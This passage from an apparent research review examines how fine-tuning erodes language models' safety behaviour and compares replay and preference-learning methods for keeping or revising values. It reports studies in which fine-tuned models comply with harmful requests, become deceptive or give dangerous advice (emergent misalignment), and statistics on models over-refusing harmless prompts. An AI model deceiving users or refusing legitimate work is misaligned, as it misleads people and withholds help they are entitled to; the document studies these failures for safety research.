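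Earlier work suggests that teaching a model to refuse from scratch takes somewhat more examples. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned pre-trained models with 7 and 13 billion weights on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 harmful instructions with safe answers written by GPT-3.5. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 of these safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 lowered it substantially, with no clear loss on general tests. With 2,000, the 7-billion-weight model wrongly balked at more than half of 50 harmless test prompts, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. These models had no alignment training to preserve. A model that already refuses harmful requests should need fewer examples, which fits the figure of 50 examples.

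Both studies count examples of refusing. Fifty examples can be enough for refusals because one rule covers most harmful requests. Honesty or fairness may take a different form in each situation, and neither study measured how many examples are needed to preserve either value.

### New data that contradict the old values

The methods differ more clearly on contaminated data. When a tenth of the data was harmful, DER's attack success rate was 2.3% after training on mathematics, 5.9% after film reviews and 1.7% after code. A-GEM's rose to 16.6%, 15.0% and 6.8%.

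Alssum and colleagues attribute A-GEM's failure to the difficulty of projecting gradients when two tasks have conflicting aims. The method's details suggest how this happens. In a batch of five, the chance of at least one harmful example is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, so conflict is frequent. Each time, A-GEM removes only the part of the update that opposes the average gradient of the stored examples it has just drawn. If the harmful example is a request for a weapon and the stored refusals concern fraud, much of the harmful update may remain. Nothing then moves the model back towards its old behaviour, so these effects can build up.

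The paper also tests three methods designed for language models. SafeInstr, its name for mixing in safety examples as Bianchi and colleagues did, is essentially plain replay. Its attack success rates were 5.8%, 6.4% and 7.2%, so DER was clearly better for mathematics and code but hardly better for film reviews. In *Lisa*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) alternate between training on alignment data and on the user's data, with a penalty that limits how far the model drifts in each phase. They added the penalty because alternation alone became unstable when the alignment phases were too short. In the tests by Alssum and colleagues, Lisa's rates of 1.8%, 6.6% and 1.2% were close to DER's. SafeLoRA, which corrects the weight changes without any stored examples, had rates of 24.4%, 72.4% and 35.5%.

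When 20% of the mathematics data was harmful, DER's attack success rate was 3.5%, and at 30% it was 4.8%. Lisa's rates were 3.9% and 7.1%, while LwF's were 55.6% and 59.9%. LwF keeps the model's internal states steady on the user's data, so it has no reliable examples of good behaviour when those data are harmful. Alssum and colleagues suggest that imitating an old model becomes difficult when the new data differ greatly from what that model learned.

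LwF appears to succeed when a tenth of the data is harmful, but that result may be a misprint. Its attack success rates of 2.7%, 2.1% and 4.3% are identical in the tables for clean and contaminated data, as are its scores on mathematics and film reviews. Three exact matches are very unlikely by chance, so the paper probably repeats one set of rates by mistake. Another of its tables lists 2.8% for clean mathematics and 2.7% for contaminated mathematics. This hints that the clean figures are wrong, but it doesn't show which figures are wrong for the other two tasks. If the contaminated figures are wrong instead, LwF may begin to fail well before a fifth of the data is harmful.

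DER probably worked because the user's harmful examples directly contradicted the stored behaviour. A model can hardly learn to grant harmful requests in general while keeping its old scores on stored refusals of similar requests. The result doesn't show that DER would protect against new data that taught flattery or dishonesty.

### The price in over-refusal

After the contaminated mathematics update, the DER model's over-refusal rate was 14.4%, against 1.3% for plain fine-tuning. The rates were 8.9% and 1.0% after film reviews, and 16.1% and 0.9% after code. Lisa's rate was even higher than DER's after mathematics and code, at 18.0% and 23.5%. LwF, which replays no stored examples, stayed at 3.0% or below.

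Plain fine-tuning is a poor baseline because a model that grants three-quarters of harmful requests will refuse few harmless ones. A better baseline is the aligned model before the update, but the paper doesn't report that model's over-refusal rate. So the 14.4% could be a new fault caused by replay or an old one that DER preserved.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, include the missing baseline. They trained the developers' aligned releases of Mistral (7 billion weights) and Llama 3 (8 billion) on code, German news summaries and science questions, one after another. Their store held 500 examples from WildJailbreak, of which 350 were harmful requests with refusals and 150 were harmless requests with helpful answers. The table shows averages over three task orders, with over-refusal measured on 500 especially difficult harmless prompts.

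| Training | Mistral: attacks succeed | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama 3: attacks succeed | Llama 3: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Plain replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| DER | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| DER++ | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

DER kept both models close to where they started, which preserved Llama's refusals of harmful requests but left Mistral's weak. Plain replay made Mistral much safer than it had ever been, but also made it refuse two-thirds of the harmless prompts. On an easier set of harmless prompts, plain replay raised Llama's over-refusal from 4.8% to 24.9%, while with DER it was 4.5%.

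Much of the 14.4% in the earlier study may therefore come from the aligned model itself. Replay may still have added to it, because Alssum and colleagues say their DER store held only unsafe prompts and refusals, with none of the harmless look-alikes from the alignment set.

The mix of stored examples also matters. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado made half of the 500 examples harmless and used DER++ on Mistral, over-refusal fell from 58.8% to 48.0% in one task order and from 64.6% to 50.0% in another, but the attack success rate rose from 8.3% to 13.8% and from 6.7% to 7.9%, respectively. A developer can therefore trade one fault for the other by changing the mix, but has to measure over-refusal to notice the problem. Mistral's code scores stayed between 53 and 54 with every method.

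### Do the results hold outside the first experiment?

In the main study, by Alssum and colleagues, the old values were unusually easy to protect. The researchers aligned the models themselves in a single stage, so the 10,000 examples they used contained everything the models had to retain, and they drew the stored examples from that same set. They also tested only one update, so a method that let the old values decline slowly would still look successful.

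The later experiment relaxes all three conditions. Its models had already been aligned by their developers, its stored examples came from a public dataset, and it applied three updates in a row. On Llama, DER ended with an attack success rate of 4.9%, slightly below the starting rate. DER++ ended below the starting rate on both models in all six task orders, averaging 7.4% for Mistral and 1.1% for Llama. For refusals at least, a developer can build a useful store without the original alignment data.

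The order of updates had a large effect when the models had no protection. Training on science questions first raised Llama's attack success rate to only 10.4%, but the rate ended at 43.3% and 52.1% in the two orders where science questions came last. A method that passes a test on one update could therefore fail on the same update later in a sequence.

Neither study tested contaminated data over several updates, because all the new data in the three-update experiment were harmless. Both studies also relied on direct harmful requests. Kim and colleagues found that disguised requests succeeded far more often than direct ones against gently trained models, and a store of plainly worded requests may leave the same weakness.

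Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tested whether replay preserves the old refusals or teaches new ones. They subtracted a model's average internal state on harmless prompts from its average state on harmful prompts, which gives a direction that earlier research has linked to refusal. Removing this direction eliminated 69% of refusals in the original Llama model, 71% after DER, and 6% after plain replay. Plain replay had apparently given the model a way of refusing that no longer depended on the old direction. The evidence is limited to 60 prompts and one layer, and the contrast was weaker on Mistral (32% for DER and 19% for plain replay). If plain replay does teach refusals afresh, the updated model will follow whatever the stored examples demonstrate, and its original alignment will matter less.

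### Values that the store leaves out

Every method that stores examples protects old behaviour through a loss on those examples. If none of them is about privacy, a change in how the model handles privacy does not raise that loss. The old privacy behaviour is then protected only indirectly, when a stored example happens to depend on the same weights.

Random selection makes such gaps likely. If 1% of the examples in the alignment data are about privacy, a random store of 50 has a 61% chance of containing none (0.99⁵⁰), and a store of 250 has an 8% chance. So 50 examples may be plenty for a common behaviour such as refusing, but usually miss one this rare. A developer with room for 250 examples could instead reserve five for each of 50 values, though nobody has shown that five are enough.

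An update can also weaken a value that has examples in the store, because these methods average over all the examples. Suppose a store holds 200 refusals and 50 examples about privacy, and an update lowers the loss by 0.1 on each refusal and raises it by 0.3 on each privacy example. The average changes by (−20 + 15)/250, or −0.02, so A-GEM would detect no conflict and allow the update. An older method, GEM, avoids this by setting a separate limit for each task, but Chaudhry and colleagues replaced those limits with a single one because GEM was too slow. A developer could restore separate limits for a handful of values with a moderate amount of extra computation.

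The over-refusal results show this imbalance. Almost a third of the examples in the Mistral store were helpful answers to harmless requests, but in the hardest test the model still learned to refuse most such requests with plain replay.

Even for a single value, the stored examples may cover too few ways of phrasing a request. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, and others on the same requests reworded as instructions to write a guide. The models trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often. Models that rejected a hateful claim when asked whether they believed it would also still write a text supporting it when told to. A model could therefore pass every stored question about its opinions while its behaviour got worse.

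There is slight evidence that replay protects more than the stored examples cover. In the three-update experiment, models with replay lost at most 1.2 points on average on the tasks they had learned earlier, while models without it lost up to 2.3 points, even though the store held no examples of those tasks. The difference is small compared with the variation between runs, and it concerns skills rather than values.

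To test whether stored examples of one value protect others, researchers could align a model for refusals, honesty and privacy, store only refusal examples, and measure all three values after a series of harmless updates. If honesty and privacy declined as much as under fine-tuning without stored examples, each value would need its own examples. Stored examples also pose a risk when norms change, because they would keep teaching the model the outdated norms.

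## What if some of the old values are meant to change?

Replay, EWC and related methods all treat a change in old behaviour as damage. That is right when the update adds a skill, but some updates are meant to change a norm. Suppose a country legalises growing cannabis at home. An assistant that used to refuse questions about growing it should now answer them. It should still refuse to explain how to make methamphetamine, and it should stay as honest as before. A penalty on all change hinders this intended change as well as the unwanted ones. It also preserves mistakes from earlier training, such as a tendency to flatter users.

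### Replacing a norm, or adding a group

The two cases that Wu and colleagues distinguish need different treatment. The cannabis rule reflects a change in what society approves of, so the model's old refusals are now wrong. When a developer adds the values of a new group, the existing values still apply. For example, people in one country may expect advice on ageing parents to start from the family's duties, while people in another expect it to start from the parents' independence. The model should keep the first kind of answer, learn the second, and learn when each applies.

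One general way to write the aim is

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σ_v w_v · D_v(θ, θ₁)

L_new is the loss on the new examples, and θ₁ denotes the model's parameters before the update. The sum runs over the old values v. D_v measures how far the model's behaviour on value v has moved, and the weight w_v sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. This weight is positive for a value that should stay and zero for an outdated one. When the update adds only a skill, the developer can use the same weight for all the old values and doesn't have to identify which old example expresses which value.

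A revision requires separating the values that should change from those that should stay, which can be difficult. For example, a model might refuse to help a 14-year-old grow cannabis both because cannabis is illegal and because children should be protected from it. Legalisation removes only the first reason.

There is some evidence that training can change one value while keeping others fixed. Nie and colleagues largely managed this in models' survey answers, though the models' behaviour elsewhere did not always match those answers.

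### Fifty new examples against a thousand old ones

Suppose the old training set contains 1,000 refusals of cannabis questions, and the developer writes 50 good answers under the new law. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the model have a single probability p of answering any such question. Training on all 1,050 examples minimises

−50 ln p − 1,000 ln(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 50/1,050, or 4.8%. The model learns both sets as well as it can and goes on refusing 95% of the time. Replaying fewer of the old refusals gives these results:

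| Outdated refusals replayed | Probability of answering |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 50 | 50% |
| 10 | 83% |
| 3 | 94% |
| 0 | 100% |

Repeating the new examples is slow, because the developer would have to show each one 20 times as often as an old one to reach 50%, and 380 times as often to reach 95%. Filtering has to be almost perfect, since a filter that finds 95% of the 1,000 outdated refusals leaves 50, and the model still refuses half the time. Storing only a random 5% of the old data makes filtering easier, because that sample would contain only about 50 outdated refusals and the same filter would leave two or three.

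A real model might also answer questions worded like the 50 new ones but refuse those worded like the old ones. A test that used only the new wording would then wrongly suggest that the revision had worked.

Deleting the outdated examples may not be enough either, because thousands of refusals remain for questions about other drugs, which resemble questions about cannabis. The developer could instead keep the 1,000 old prompts and rewrite their answers. The prompts already show where the norm applies, so this would bring the total to 1,050 examples of the new norm. With preference pairs, the developer would swap the labels. Bhatia and colleagues found that swapped labels could change a model's stance substantially, though they did not first teach a stance and then reverse it.

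Methods that store no examples have the same problem. If the old model answered 1% of cannabis questions, a KL penalty of strength 1 on those prompts would keep the revised model from answering more than about 50% of them.

The problem is different when the 50 examples come from a new group. If the model can't tell who is asking, it gives the new group's answer 4.8% of the time, and deleting the 1,000 older examples would only shift the neglect to the group they came from. If each example states the relevant context, such as the user's country, the two sets no longer contradict each other. The developer must still choose what the model does when it doesn't know the context.

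### COPR: an ideal model for each past task

*COPR* (2024) builds on the formula for the ideal result of a round of preference training, which multiplies the previous model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β). Nobody can compute this for every possible answer, so COPR uses only the answers that people have ranked for a prompt:

P*(y) = π_old(y) exp(r(y)/β) / (sum of the same product over the ranked answers)

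Here π_old is the model before the current task. The rewards come directly from the ranking. With J answers, the answer ranked j-th from the bottom gets a reward of (2j − J − 1)/J, so two answers get −0.5 and 0.5. If π_old gives both answers equal probability and β is 1, the target probabilities are 0.73 for the preferred answer and 0.27 for the other. Training moves the model toward these fixed targets, whereas DPO keeps widening the gap between the two answers.

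The method then works as follows:

1. Train the model towards the targets for the new task, with an ordinary supervised loss on the best answer.
2. Store a share of the examples, normally 5%, with their targets.
3. During the next task, measure the KL divergence between the current model and the stored targets of each past task. The limit for each task is the divergence at the start of the update.
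4. Raise the weight of a past task's penalty while its divergence is above the limit, and lower it while the divergence is below.

The main experiment trained a Llama model with 7 billion weights on three tasks in turn. The first was helpful and harmless question answering (35,200 training examples), the second was summarising Reddit posts (14,800), and the third was continuing film reviews in a positive tone (24,900). By the third task the store held about 2,500 examples. Separate models scored the answers from 0 to 1.

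| Training | Average score at the end | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no protection | 0.720 | 0.043 |
| Supervised with EWC | 0.736 | 0.013 |
| Supervised with DER++ | 0.743 | 0.018 |
| DPO with replay | 0.758 | 0.024 |
| COPR | 0.774 | 0.029 |

COPR finished highest because it learned the tasks better, even though it forgot more than EWC, DER++ or DPO with replay. Retraining on all the data with reinforcement learning averaged 0.786. Storing 1% of the old data instead of 5% lowered COPR's score only to 0.764, while removing the penalties for past tasks lowered it to 0.700.

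None of the three tasks reverses an earlier one, and the formula suggests that COPR would handle a reversal badly. If a later task rejects the answer that an earlier one preferred, the previous model starts by giving that answer a probability of 0.73. The new reward cancels the old one, so the target becomes 0.5 for each answer, and a model that reached it would have no preference. The supervised loss would push the new answer's probability above 0.5, but the penalty for the old task would push the old answer's probability back towards 0.73, with a weight that grows for as long as the conflict lasts.

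Because each past task has its own penalty, a developer could delete the one for an outdated task. That doesn't help when the outdated norm is a small part of a broad task such as harmless question answering.

### CPPO: learning from some answers and holding on to others

The example that motivates Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *CPPO*, is a real change of norms. Government policy and public opinion on COVID-19 shifted between the first cases and herd immunity, and they argue that a model should keep up. Their method extends PPO, which trains a model on a reward model's scores. CPPO adds a penalty for changing an answer's probability and gives each answer x two weights, a for learning and b for retention. Leaving out a term that trains PPO's own estimate of future reward, the objective is

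maximise the average of a(x) · PPO(x) − b(x) · (log π_θ(x) − log π_old(x))²

The weights depend on how probable the answer was and how well it scored:

| Probability | Reward | Weight for learning | Weight for retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Raised | Raised |
| High | Low | Raised | Lowered |
| Low | High | Raised | Lowered |
| Low | Low | Lowered | Lowered |

"High" and "low" mean at least k standard deviations above or below the average. If an answer is closer to the average than that on either measure, both weights stay at 1.

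The treatment in the second row suits a reversed norm because it increases learning and reduces retention for answers that the model gives confidently but people now reject. This works only if the reward model's scores for those answers have changed, and Zhang and colleagues update the reward model with a method that protects its old scores. Their derivation also assumes that the new reward model scores old material much as the previous one did, which is false when a norm has reversed.

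The thresholds can also preserve outdated answers while the model still mostly follows the old norm. Suppose answers that follow the new norm score 1, outdated answers score 0, and a share s of the model's answers follows the new norm. The average score is then s and the standard deviation is √(s(1 − s)). With k at 1, an outdated answer counts as low only if s − √(s(1 − s)) is at least zero, which requires s to be at least one half. Until then, outdated answers keep their full retention weight. The rare new answers can get a higher weight for learning, so the revision might still start from them.

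The experiments trained a small GPT-2 to summarise posts from Reddit's relationships forum, then posts from other forums on subjects such as books and cooking. CPPO stored no old data. A larger reward model trained on all the preferences did the final scoring. CPPO scored 3.207 on the two test sets together, compared with 2.612 for PPO, 2.801 for PPO with EWC and 2.666 for retraining on both datasets. Its score on the first task rose by 0.161 after training on the second, while PPO's fell by 0.080.

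People want much the same from a summary in both forums, so the second task probably reinforced the first. The scoring model also rated human-written summaries at 2.903, below CPPO's. In a test with a larger version of the summarizing model, people judged summaries of 100 posts and rated the human-written ones at 4.90, CPPO's at 4.73 and PPO's at 4.37. The reward scores therefore probably overstate how good CPPO's summaries are.

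### LifeAlign: a memory of earlier updates

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LifeAlign*, criticise both earlier methods for testing too few tasks to capture real shifts in values. Their own method has two parts. The first changes the DPO loss. If m is the reward margin of a pair, the new loss is

L = −(1 − σ(m))² log σ(m)

The added factor shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs the model already gets right have less effect. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the margin up.

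| Margin | DPO | LifeAlign's loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 1.08 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.005 |

Each round mixes stored examples with the new ones. Afterwards, a random 20% of the new task's data is added to the fixed-size store, and the oldest examples are removed when the store is full.

When 1,000 old pairs directly contradict 50 revised ones, a model trained with LifeAlign's loss still prefers the old answer, but less strongly than one trained with DPO. The margin in favour of the old answer settles at about 1.1 with LifeAlign's loss and 3.0 with DPO. As a revision begins to succeed, the margins of the outdated pairs fall, and LifeAlign's loss then produces a stronger gradient toward the old answers.

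The second part of LifeAlign edits the weight changes after each task. It first splits the new LoRA update into separate directions and keeps the strongest ones, enough to hold 90% of the update's total squared size. It drops the others as noise, although they might contain a revision taught by a few dozen examples. It then compares what is left with the stored updates from earlier tasks, one edited update per task. It keeps the part at right angles to all of them and halves the rest.

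Halving is the wrong operation when the developer wants to reverse an earlier change. Suppose an early task moved two weights by (4, 0), and the developer now wants to undo that and add something new, which takes an update of (−4, 3). LifeAlign halves the first component and applies (−2, 3). The total change is then (2, 3) instead of (0, 3), so half of the outdated change remains.

Li and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on six public datasets, one after another. These covered general instructions, questions with human-written answers, harmlessness, helpfulness, safety, and truthfulness. The table shows a language-model judge's scores out of 100 and the average change in scores on earlier tasks (backward transfer).

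| Training | Average score at the end | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequence | 39.72 | −9.21 |
| EWC | 46.15 | −11.82 |
| CPPO | 46.05 | −10.20 |
| Replay | 49.11 | −6.66 |
| LifeAlign | 57.42 | +1.31 |
| All six tasks at once | 57.01 | – |

Editing the updates accounted for most of LifeAlign's reduction in forgetting. Backward transfer was −0.01 with the editing alone and −4.47 with the new loss alone. LifeAlign did not do better on every value, and on the harmlessness task it ended at 54.38, compared with 61.81 for EWC. On a Mistral model, LifeAlign's backward transfer was −1.74.

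### Nobody tested a reversal

| Method | Old data stored | Tasks in sequence | Deliberately reversed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPR | 5% of each past task (1% to 10% tested) | 3 | None |
| CPPO | None | 2 | None |
| LifeAlign | 20% of each task, up to a fixed limit, plus one weight update per task | 6 | None |

All three papers present their methods as ways to follow changing preferences, but their experiments test whether a model can add preferences. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in some of this data, but the model is supposed to keep both.

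Backward transfer, the usual measure, would also count a successful reversal as a failure. Suppose a model learns six tasks, and the sixth deliberately reverses the first, so that the score on the first falls from 60 to 0 while the scores on the other four stay the same. Backward transfer is then −60/5, or −12, about as bad as EWC's result in the LifeAlign experiment. A fair test would remove the outdated norm from the old test set and report separately how fully the model adopted the new one. It would also add a later, unrelated update to see whether the old norm came back.

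### Repairing one fault at a time

A developer may want to correct a fault instead of changing a norm. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), describes AI agents that search for training methods that correct such faults. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten faults, including sycophancy, deception and privacy violations, in open models with 2 to 7 billion weights. Each method had about 30 minutes of training time on one graphics processor. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model.

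Each method was scored on how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result it closed, combined over several tests of the same fault. The best methods closed 26% of the gap for sycophancy, 67% for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) and 82% for deception. The top method for each fault also beat the original model on a test the agents never saw.

In these runs, the standard check for side effects covered general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions, but not the other nine faults. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that a repair could cause a different fault without affecting the score. A follow-up on jailbreaks shows how this can happen. When agents optimised a single test, HarmBench, the methods that a separate check rejected for over-refusal closed 80.1% of the distance on average, while the accepted methods closed 28.6%.

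Two larger runs did check for other losses. The agents trained models with 32 and 72 billion weights, and an automated auditor scored ten kinds of bad behaviour across 548 conversations. The researchers rejected any version that became significantly worse on any of the ten or that refused more harmless requests than the original model. On the smaller model, 116 of 340 versions improved on all ten. Helping with serious harm was the behaviour that most often got worse, in 135 versions, but the check for significant worsening rejected only two. Refusing more harmless requests was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections. The highest-scoring rejected version closed 48% of the gap to perfect behaviour, compared with 22% for the best accepted version.

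So repairing many faults together need not damage other behaviours much, if the developer measures all of them and rejects the versions that fail. This doesn't show that a repair aimed at one fault is safe. The list of ten behaviours also left out privacy, social bias and power seeking, which were on the first list, so losses there could have gone unseen.

The most relevant result for scarce data comes from a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.8. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about 2,400 training examples for an early version that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Training on these examples closed 65% of the distance on an audit of ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model. The researchers again rejected versions that got significantly worse on any of the ten. But the agent had optimised for that audit, and the early version had less alignment to lose than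 a finished model.

The sycophancy runs also suggest a way to keep an old model's behaviour without keeping its fault. Supervised fine-tuning alone closed 4.5% of the distance. Adding a KL penalty that kept the model close to a frozen copy of itself raised this to 18.7%. The best method closed 26.4%. It first corrected the copy by pushing its internal states away from sycophancy, then trained the model to imitate the corrected copy. These are single runs on one model with 2 billion weights, so the method needs testing on other faults and on norms that have changed.

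### Who decides what stays

None of these methods can identify which values are outdated. COPR preserves whatever its stored rankings express, CPPO follows its reward model, and LifeAlign tries to protect every earlier update. Somebody decides which values to keep before training starts, often without describing it as a decision about values.

The values a model learns depend partly on who compares the answers. *COPR* warns that its preference data come from particular groups, such as native English speakers, and may not suit everyone. The number of examples from each group also matters. If one group supplies 1,000 examples and another 50, the loss gives the first group 20 times the weight, whatever the size of the two populations. Taking a majority vote on each pair can also give one group's preferences too much weight. If 60% of annotators prefer one answer to every question on a topic,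 the training data can record that preference as unanimous.

What counts as a fault is also a choice. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, report that their automated agent reduced political bias in language models, but someone first had to define an unbiased answer. In the CPPO paper, Zhang, Lei and colleagues write that a model should behave in line with current government policies. Many people would accept that for vaccination schedules but reject it for censorship.

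Developers can at least make the choice of what to change visible. Solaiman and Dennison wrote down the position they wanted on each topic before they wrote any examples. Before an update, the developer could likewise list the old norms, mark each one as kept, replaced or limited to certain contexts, and name who approved the change. The developer could then use the list to identify which stored examples to rewrite and which old tests should now give a different result. People affected by a norm could also dispute an entry before training, which is hard to do when the decision exists only as a thousand labelled pairs.

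## Can anyone tell after each update that the old values survived?

After listing the norms that an update should preserve, a developer still has to check that the trained model follows them, usually by running the same test prompts before and after the update and comparing the scores. But a score can change by chance, an average can hide a large loss for one group, and the model may have started misbehaving in a way that none of the prompts test.

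### The same training, different scores

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues measured how much a safety score varies when nothing important has changed, in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (June 2025). They fine-tuned two models, a Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights and a Mistral with 7 billion, on 14,624 examples from either Dolly or Alpaca. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which control details such as the order of the examples, and saved a copy after each of five passes through the data. They gave each copy 440 unsafe requests, and another model judged whether it complied.

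The seed, the number of passes, the dataset and the sampling temperature (how much randomness goes into choosing each token) all affected the score. In the most extreme case, Llama models trained for four passes on Dolly complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another, a gap of about 40 requests. Testing the same model five times also gave different results. For example, when asked for an attack on Asian students, one Llama model produced a rebuke on one attempt and the attack on another.

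A range of nine points among five runs suggests a standard deviation of about four points. A developer comparing two single runs would then need a gap of about 11 points to be fairly confident that it wasn't due to chance. If each score were an average of five runs, a gap of about five points would be enough. These figures are close to a worst case, since scores near 0% or 100% usually vary less. The largest improvements from dark experience replay are too big to be plausibly due to chance. But researchers often compare methods using single runs, and some of the smaller gaps between methods may be due to chance.

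The judge's scores are also uncertain. It counted one Llama answer, a harmless remark about the economy, as compliance with a request for insults. A rise in compliance therefore doesn't always mean an equal rise in harmful text.

Fraser and colleagues also trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, which did much less damage than training on the original answers. So most of the damage came from the content or format of the original answers rather than from fine-tuning itself. It is less clear whether the damage was a loss of alignment. The paper calls both models instruction-tuned but links to versions that were only pre-trained. If the researchers used those versions, the models had little alignment to lose and may just have learned to comply.

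### Which groups lose most

A steady average can hide opposite changes in individual pairs of answers. It can also hide uneven losses across groups of people, and Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence of this in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*. They trained a pre-trained Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on a safety task and then a capability task, or in the reverse order, and averaged the results over three seeds.

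Of the three safety tasks, ToxiGenQA asks whether a statement about a demographic group is toxic, BBQ asks questions that invite a stereotyped answer, and SaFeRDialogues requires the model to respond well after someone objects to an offensive remark. The capability tasks were science questions (ARC) and two sets of common-sense questions. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on the safety task when it learned that task first.

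| Safety task | After ARC | After CommonsenseQA | After CommonsenseQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGenQA | 6.9 | 4.0 | 38.1 |
| BBQ | 43.5 | 46.9 | 13.5 |
| SaFeRDialogues | 3.2 | 0.8 | 4.4 |

The average loss was 17.9 points. When the capability task came first, the model lost an average of only 3.8 points on it, and the loss was smaller in all nine pairings. Ung and colleagues link the difference to curvature, which was higher after training on ToxiGenQA or BBQ than after the capability tasks. Curvature explained 85% of the variation in average forgetting, but across only six tasks.

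The content of the training questions may also matter. Many BBQ questions give too little information to answer, so the correct response is that nobody can tell. Science questions always have an answer, so training on them may teach the model to pick one even when it should decline. That would be a real but narrow loss of caution. After training on CommonsenseQA 2.0, which has only yes-or-no answers, the model scored 53% on the two-choice ToxiGenQA, little better than guessing. It may have stopped following the answer format as well as losing some of its ability to recognise toxic statements.

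To measure how unevenly the loss falls, Ung and colleagues define biased forgetting for a group g as

(accuracy lost on examples about g) − (accuracy lost overall)

If accuracy falls by 20 points on statements about one group and by 12 points overall, the biased forgetting for that group is 8 points. In all three ToxiGenQA runs, accuracy fell most on statements about Muslims. Jewish and Native American people were also among the five worst-affected of the 13 groups. On BBQ, questions about age and disability were among the four worst-affected of nine categories. The largest biased forgetting was 10.1 points. Overall ToxiGenQA accuracy fell by 38.1 points in that run, so accuracy for the worst-affected group fell by about 48 points.

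Some group would come out worst even if the groups didn't really differ, and with about 340 test examples per group, an error of a few points is likely. The ranking of groups was fairly similar after different capability tasks, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But every ranking used the same test questions, so a few questions whose answers change unusually easily with training could have produced the same pattern. The tests also measure whether a model recognises prejudice, not whether it writes prejudiced text.

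Retraining on a random 5% of the safety data brought average accuracy almost back to its earlier level. A developer would still need a separate score for each group to know whether they had all recovered equally.

### Misbehaviour that the training data never showed

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to misbehave on one narrow task can also misbehave on unrelated ones. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original experiment. The researchers fine-tuned models to write code with security holes that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. In conversations unrelated to code, the models then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. Models trained to write secure code for the same requests did not, and in the original tests neither did models trained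 on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate purpose such as a class.

A model can fit the insecure code by learning to misbehave only when it writes code, or by becoming worse in general. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites work suggesting that the general solution has a lower loss and is more stable, which may explain why training tends to find it.

This differs from forgetting, at least in principle, because the model takes up new behaviours, such as giving bad advice in answer to an innocent question, instead of only losing old ones. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) helps to separate the two with an experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training to refuse harmful requests. After fine-tuning on incorrect answers, this version became about as broadly misaligned as the safety-trained one. Its misalignment could not have come from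 forgetting refusals, because it had never learned them.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the effect as an erosion of earlier alignment, and *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) classes it as a kind of catastrophic forgetting. The GPT-4o experiment doesn't fully rule out erosion, because that version had still learned to be helpful and could have lost some of that helpfulness. But if erosion were the only cause, misaligned models should behave much like pre-trained ones. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the alignment scores of the two usually differ in both average and spread, with some signs of a positive correlation.

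A developer who tests only the old refusals could miss the problem whatever its cause. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models with 4 to 70 billion weights on thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They then scored eight kinds of bad behaviour on 3,202 test items, leaving out items on the same subject as the training data. They report each change as a share of the room there was for the behaviour to get worse:

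shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 60% of test answers before training and 80% afterwards, the shift is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. The table shows averages over the thirteen datasets for six of the models.

| Model | Change in refusal rate (points) | Shift in deception | Shift in dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 (14 billion weights) | −6.3 | 0.641 | 0.643 |
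| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | −4.1 | 0.446 | 0.275 |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | +2.5 | 0.587 | 0.083 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | +3.8 | 0.583 | 0.105 |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion) | +0.9 | 0.425 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3.8 (27 billion) | 0.0 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

All three Gemma models refused slightly more often after training, yet they became much more deceptive. A developer who only counted refusals might have concluded that the update had made them safer. The refusal rate is an average over all test items, including many that don't call for a refusal, so refusals of harmful requests could have fallen even though the average rose.

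For twelve of the thirteen datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained models on the same prompts with good answers. These models showed almost no shift, so the bad answers caused the change, not fine-tuning itself. The results are still limited because each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, and the scores come from language-model judges. Deception rates were also already 46% to 70% before training. Ministral lost 6.7 points on capability tests, so some of its apparent misalignment may be confusion. Qwen3.8 hardly changed, perhaps because the LoRA adapters did not modify the main mechanism in many of its layers.

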